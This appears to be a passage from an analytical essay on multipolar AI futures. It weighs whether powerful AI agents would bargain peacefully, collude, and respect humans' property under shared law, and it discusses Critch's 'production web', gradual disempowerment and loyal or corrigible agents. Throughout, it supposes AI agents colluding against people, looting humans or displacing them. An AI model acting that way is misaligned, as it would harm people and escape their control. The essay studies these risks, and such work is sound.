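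An AI agent, B, might be able to bind its future self, for instance by writing a promise into its code and letting A check that B can't remove it. The promise would also have to bind B's copies and any more capable successor it built. This ability would do more than anything else to keep a shifting balance peaceful, but it also creates a risk of incompatible commitments, which people rarely face in so pure a form. If A irrevocably commits to taking at least 60 per cent of what they are dividing, and B does the same before learning of A's commitment, they have to fight even though neither wanted to. Such agents would need to agree on how to make binding promises, preferably before any of them makes one.

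Fearon's last cause is an *indivisible* stake, one the two sides can't share, such as a throne. He doubted that this explains many wars, since the winner can usually compensate the loser with something else. AI agents could also draw lots for the stake, as in the earlier example of two systems tossing a coin for control of the world. This works only if the loser accepts the result, which is a commitment problem. Agents that could solve that problem would have little reason to fight over an indivisible stake.

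Inspection and binding promises wouldn't remove every cause of conflict. A and B might both want to settle but disagree about how to divide things, with one demanding equal shares and the other shares in proportion to power. They could avoid this by choosing a rule in advance. Spite is harder to deal with. In the example with losses of 0.1 each, if each agent valued the other's losses as much as avoiding its own, war would leave neither worse off by its own standards, and the range of acceptable deals would vanish. Developers could reduce this risk by not training agents in contests that reward hurting an opponent. Agents with completely opposed goals are the least able to collude, but a developer who tries to prevent collusion by making agents hate one another's success also makes war between them more likely.

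### Settling without a fight

There are good reasons to think very capable agents would seldom fight. Many human wars begin because leaders overestimate their chances, care about glory, or don't risk their own lives. An agent without these failings would want to avoid the waste of war, and the more accurately two agents could predict a war's result, the more easily they could divide things accordingly instead of fighting. They might also be able to verify each other's promises. If all this works, conflict between superhuman agents would be rarer than conflict between states.

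The case for a balance between powerful agents is weakest when it matters most, while their relative power is changing quickly. Agents would have to build trustworthy methods of inspection and commitment during this period, but an agent that stopped to build them, or let a rival inspect it, might fall behind or expose a weakness. Agents could be able to do great damage well before they could prove anything to one another. Developers could help by working on these methods early, though better methods of commitment would also help agents collude against people.

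A peaceful settlement may not preserve the balance either. If agents divide the world according to who would win a war, the settlement shifts towards the fastest-growing agent every time they renegotiate. Its rivals may give up their power a little at a time, because each concession is better than a fight they would probably lose. In 133 BC, the last king of Pergamon, a wealthy state in what is now Turkey, left his kingdom to Rome in his will. A group of AI agents could similarly end up under a single ruler without any of them breaking a rule or using force. To prevent this, they would have to limit how much power any agent may acquire, whether by agreement or by force, and make the limit binding while they were still roughly equal.

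## Whether a balance among AIs would protect human beings

Even if AI agents kept the peace among themselves, it isn't obvious that this would protect human beings. Ten agents of about equal strength might solve the problems of fighting and colluding, watch one another, and go years without any of them growing too strong or robbing another. The human beings living among them might own a little land and a few companies but have almost no power to defend either. In the coalition model, the strong members dropped a very weak one simply to share what it had, and the ten agents might do the same to humans.

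### Living under the machines' own law

The economist Robin Hanson gives one reason for hope in *Prefer law to values* (2009). He asks what we would look for in a country where we had to retire. With few skills to offer, we would mostly want the inhabitants to respect our property, and we would care much less about their values. Hanson thinks people should judge a future full of far more capable robots in the same way. If the robots kept the peace with us under the law they used among themselves, we could live on our savings in a "comfortable if not central place".

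Unlike the trade Salib and Goldstein hope for, this arrangement doesn't require people to do useful work. Hanson (2016) suggests in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* that a robot economy might double roughly every month and that asset values should grow about as fast. At that rate, $1,000 of shares would be worth about $4 million after a year. But Hanson says people without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve.

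His 2009 essay doesn't explain why strong robots would keep applying their law to people who couldn't enforce it. Katja Grace, who had found the idea unlikely, offers an explanation in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. She describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with the victim whenever some members try to dominate others. An agent that wants the group to abandon a minority has to recruit a majority, and the more agents it approaches, the more likely it is that one will report it.

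Her other reason is precedent. After a majority has looted one minority, everyone will expect the next attempt to find more support, and some of the looters may be the next victims. Guive Assadi makes a similar argument in *The case for AI property rights*. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he proposes giving AIs property of their own, so that they come to rely on the system and have a reason not to undermine it.

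Even a slight fear of precedent could protect people who own very little. If humans own 1 per cent of everything and each of the ten agents owns 9.9 per cent, robbing humans would raise each agent's share to 10 per cent. An agent would be worse off on average if the robbery created more than a 1 per cent chance of its losing everything later. But if humans owned half, each agent could double its share from 5 to 10 per cent, and only a risk above 50 per cent would deter it. The argument is weaker when humans own a larger share, and at present they own practically everything. AI agents would have the most to gain from taking property if they became strong enough to do so before they had earned much of it.

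Grace recognises that an agent stronger than all the others combined could ignore the law. Having only a few strong agents is also a problem, because an organiser needs to recruit five others for a majority among ten equals, but only one among three. The presence of billions of powerless people makes no difference to this, as long as enough powerful agents uphold the law.

Grace worries more about a clear dividing line. If every agent can see that only humans will be looted, none has reason to fear the precedent, and each can guess which side the others will take. It is hard to think of a clearer line than the one between people and machines. Grace would blur it with many kinds of robots, mixtures of human and machine, and ties of trade and friendship. She thinks separate laws for the two groups would be a terrible mistake. Hanson, in *Chalmers Reply #2*, similarly recommends using the same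 institutions within each group as between them. Shared ownership might help too, since an agent that confiscated a company's human-held shares would alarm the AI agents that held the rest.

Hanson compares humans living among AIs to retirees, whom we rarely kill and rob. An Econlib review (2016) calls his argument "much weaker than it looks", and the comparison is weak in one respect, because most workers expect to retire and so have a reason to protect retirees. Hanson was writing mainly about *emulations*, computer models of particular human brains. They would also retire, so they would have a reason to protect retired humans. Other AI agents might never age, but newer ones could overtake them. Most agents in a group that grows unequally will eventually fall behind, so they would benefit from a rule against robbing agents that have fallen behind. The leader would benefit least, and nothing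 would force the others to extend the rule to people.

Hanson himself worries most that the machine civilisation might be unstable. Emulations running a thousand times faster than humans could go through a few thousand years of history in a few years. A legal system that lasted three centuries of their time, longer than most human constitutions have survived, would protect us for less than four months.

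### Where forbearance stops

Hart warned that a system of mutual restraint may cover only a dominant group. In slave-owning societies, he wrote, the masters could lose all sense that slaves were human beings. He added that the force a legal system uses against criminals can also keep another group in permanent subjection. American courts enforced contracts between slaveholders and, under the same law, treated enslaved people as property. This didn't make slaveholders fear that they would be enslaved next, because race visibly marked who could be enslaved.

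European empires behaved similarly abroad. In the winter of 1884–85, fourteen governments met in Berlin to agree on rules for trade and for new claims on the African coast, and no African ruler took part. By 1914, Britain, France and Germany had taken most of the continent without fighting one another for it. Rivalry did not always help the weaker side, either. Russia and Japan were rivals, but both sent troops to suppress the Boxer uprising in China in 1900, less than four years before they went to war with each other.

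Some weaker peoples kept their rights by playing strong powers off against each other. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, protected their lands for decades by dealing with both the French and the British. They lost much of this bargaining power when France gave up its mainland North American colonies in 1763. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina. In 1896 Britain and France promised each other not to send troops into its central river basin, and Siam stayed independent, though it lost outlying territory to both.

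Siam was protected partly by its position. A strong power may want to keep land out of a rival's hands whether or not the owner can defend it, so AI agents might prefer leaving human property alone to seeing a competitor take it. But they could also divide it, as Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland between 1772 and 1795, partly so that none of them would gain too much on the others. The partitions preserved the balance among the three powers but eliminated Poland. Human property such as computing power and electricity would be easier to divide than provinces.

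The most encouraging case is Kuwait. When Iraq annexed it in 1990, a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqis out within seven months. Kuwait could contribute little to the fighting, and other governments had reason to fear the precedent. They also didn't want Iraq to control Kuwait's oil, so it is hard to say how much of the rescue was due to shared law.

Chosen examples cannot show how often the weak keep their rights. AI also differs from colonisation in ways that could make people safer or less safe. AI agents are starting out inside human legal systems, and people can influence what the agents want, whereas no colonised people helped design its colonisers. But empires needed local farmers, porters and soldiers, who could sometimes bargain or rebel, while agents with good enough robots would not need human labour.

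### Harm that nobody intends

People could also be ruined without any agent deciding to rob them. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several stories in which this happens. *Multipolar* means having several powerful agents instead of one.

The main story starts with software that can do a manager's job. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry. The most automated companies make deals faster than the rest and trade increasingly with one another. Eventually they include builders, utilities and robotic manufacturers, and form a "production web" that can run without outside help. The companies replace their workers, giving them generous payoffs, and sell people goods at very low prices.

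Because human banks are too slow for them, these companies switch to digital currencies, and auditors can no longer follow the money. Proving in court that companies harm consumers is difficult when they keep lowering prices. By the time people are certain that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. The companies keep producing until they have used up or destroyed resources that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

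Critch then changes the story so that engineers lose their jobs before managers, or banks automate themselves instead of losing business, and the result is the same. He calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that tends to reach its result whichever agents carry out the steps. Competition keeps it going, because faster producers replace slower ones. If a government shut down one harmful company, another could take over its business. In the fastest version, three networks of self-reproducing factories divide the Earth into sectors and coexist without conflict, but people still die out.

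A small disadvantage can matter if competition lasts long enough. Suppose half the economy belongs to companies that protect the water supply and grow by 8 per cent a year, while the other half belongs to companies that don't protect it and grow by 10 per cent. After 50 years, the careful companies' share has fallen from 50 to about 29 per cent. Critch would both build agents that care about human survival and reduce the competitive pressure, which he thinks are valuable and arguably necessary steps. He acknowledges that nobody has worked out how much pressure would be tolerable.

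In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson questions whether people would let competition go so far. He is discussing a different paper, but the objection applies to Critch too. If a few states and companies control the leading AI systems, the people in charge have strong reasons to stop a race that would kill them, and AI could help them reach an agreement. A rule that bound every company would also put none of them at a disadvantage. Critch's stories contain a partial answer. In them, countries with looser rules attract the automated companies, and people who depend on those companies resist a shutdown. Governments have cooperated well in phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but much less well in cutting carbon dioxide emissions.

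Davidson has in mind *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, which argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. In its account, AI first replaces workers and then takes over economic decisions. A government that no longer relies on its citizens' labour has less reason to please them, and AI increasingly drafts and carries out its laws. AI also produces more and more of what people read and watch. Davidson particularly likes the paper's point that cultures have so far had to keep their members alive and productive, and would no longer have to once AI did the work. The losses reinforce one another, because people with less income have less political influence, which makes it harder for them to win laws that would restore their income.

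Davidson's main criticism is that this takes power from most people but not from all of them. Suppose workers now earn 60 per cent of national income and the owners of capital 40. If AI did all the work and earned no wages, owners would receive all of it. Humans as a group would have the same share as before, but workers without shares would have no income. Even if AIs earned wages, people could make so many copies that competition drove the wages down, or tax them at more than half. He therefore expects extreme concentration of power. He can't see how a president or the head of an AI company would lose power while an honest, very capable AI was warning them about it. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

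Davidson describes these notes as rough, but the objection is a good one, though it offers little comfort to the worker. The owners are also safe only if their AI managers are honest, and Davidson accepts that mildly misaligned systems could bring about the paper's outcome. People might buy assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, leaving companies little reason to sell anything better.

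Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the paper leaves out resistance and considers only feedback that makes matters worse. People who expect to lose their livelihoods may organise against AI well before it replaces them. He thinks that expecting very advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives. This makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that resistance would succeed. Strikes and votes work best while companies need workers and governments need voters, so people would have to act before they had lost much.

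### Whose agents they are

The shared-law argument is about AIs that no one controls, but particular people or states may control powerful agents. If five governments each have an obedient agent with a fifth of the total power, those governments are the members of the coalition. They can use their agents to protect their citizens' property, whether or not the agents have their own reasons to spare humans.

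People hold this power only as long as the agents stay loyal. A mutual check helps because one disloyal agent would face four loyal ones. It helps much less if the agents' developers used the same model or training method, because all five could then turn disloyal together.

Loyal agents protect the people they serve, but a country without one might end up in Poland's position, and citizens of a country with one still depend on whoever gives it orders. Loyal agents would also pursue their owners' conflicts. In another of Critch's stories, two countries deter each other with systems that retaliate automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone, even though each system stays loyal to its government. Loyal agents could also build the production web if every owner told them to keep up with the competition.

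Contributors to a LessWrong discussion, *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, disagree about whether loyal AI would be enough to prevent disempowerment. One thinks the problem would largely go away if engineers could build *corrigible* AI, which acts as part of someone else's project instead of pursuing its own. Another points out that Kulveit and colleagues don't accept this. It is unclear whether they doubt that everyone would get such an AI, or think people would lose power even if everyone had one. A corrigible AI could at least warn its owner and negotiate for her, but she would still need some bargaining power.

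The arrangements demand different things of *alignment*, the work of making AI systems want what people intend.

| Arrangement | What the agents must want | What else must be true | Who is still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents loyal to many people or states | To do what their owners ask | Most stay loyal at the same time | People whom no agent serves |
| Independent agents under a law shared with people | Lasting security for their own property | No agent outweighs the rest, and humans are not an obvious exception | People who own nothing |
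| Independent agents without a shared law | People's welfare | Enough of the strongest agents want it | Everyone, if the agents' concern fades |

The shared-law arrangement looks the least demanding because the agents needn't care about people, but they do need to care about their own distant future. An agent that wants to finish one enormous project next year won't worry much about a precedent that might hurt it in ten years. Designers would have to rule out such goals, which is also an alignment problem. Assadi thinks property rights for AIs would encourage companies to work on alignment, because a company could recover the expense of training an AI only if the AI chose to hand over part of its wages.

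Even quite weak direct concern for people could protect them. When humans own 1 per cent of all wealth, each of the ten agents gives up only about a hundredth of its own wealth by leaving them alone. But the agents must care about the right thing. An agent that valued only the survival of our species might keep a few thousand of us in a reserve and take the rest of the land.

If people start with loyal agents, they can grant them independence later, under a law both sides have already lived under, but they probably couldn't make agents loyal that were independent from the start and far more capable than humans. This is a reason to start with loyal agents, but only if many people control them. Otherwise, the few in control would decide what happens to everyone else.
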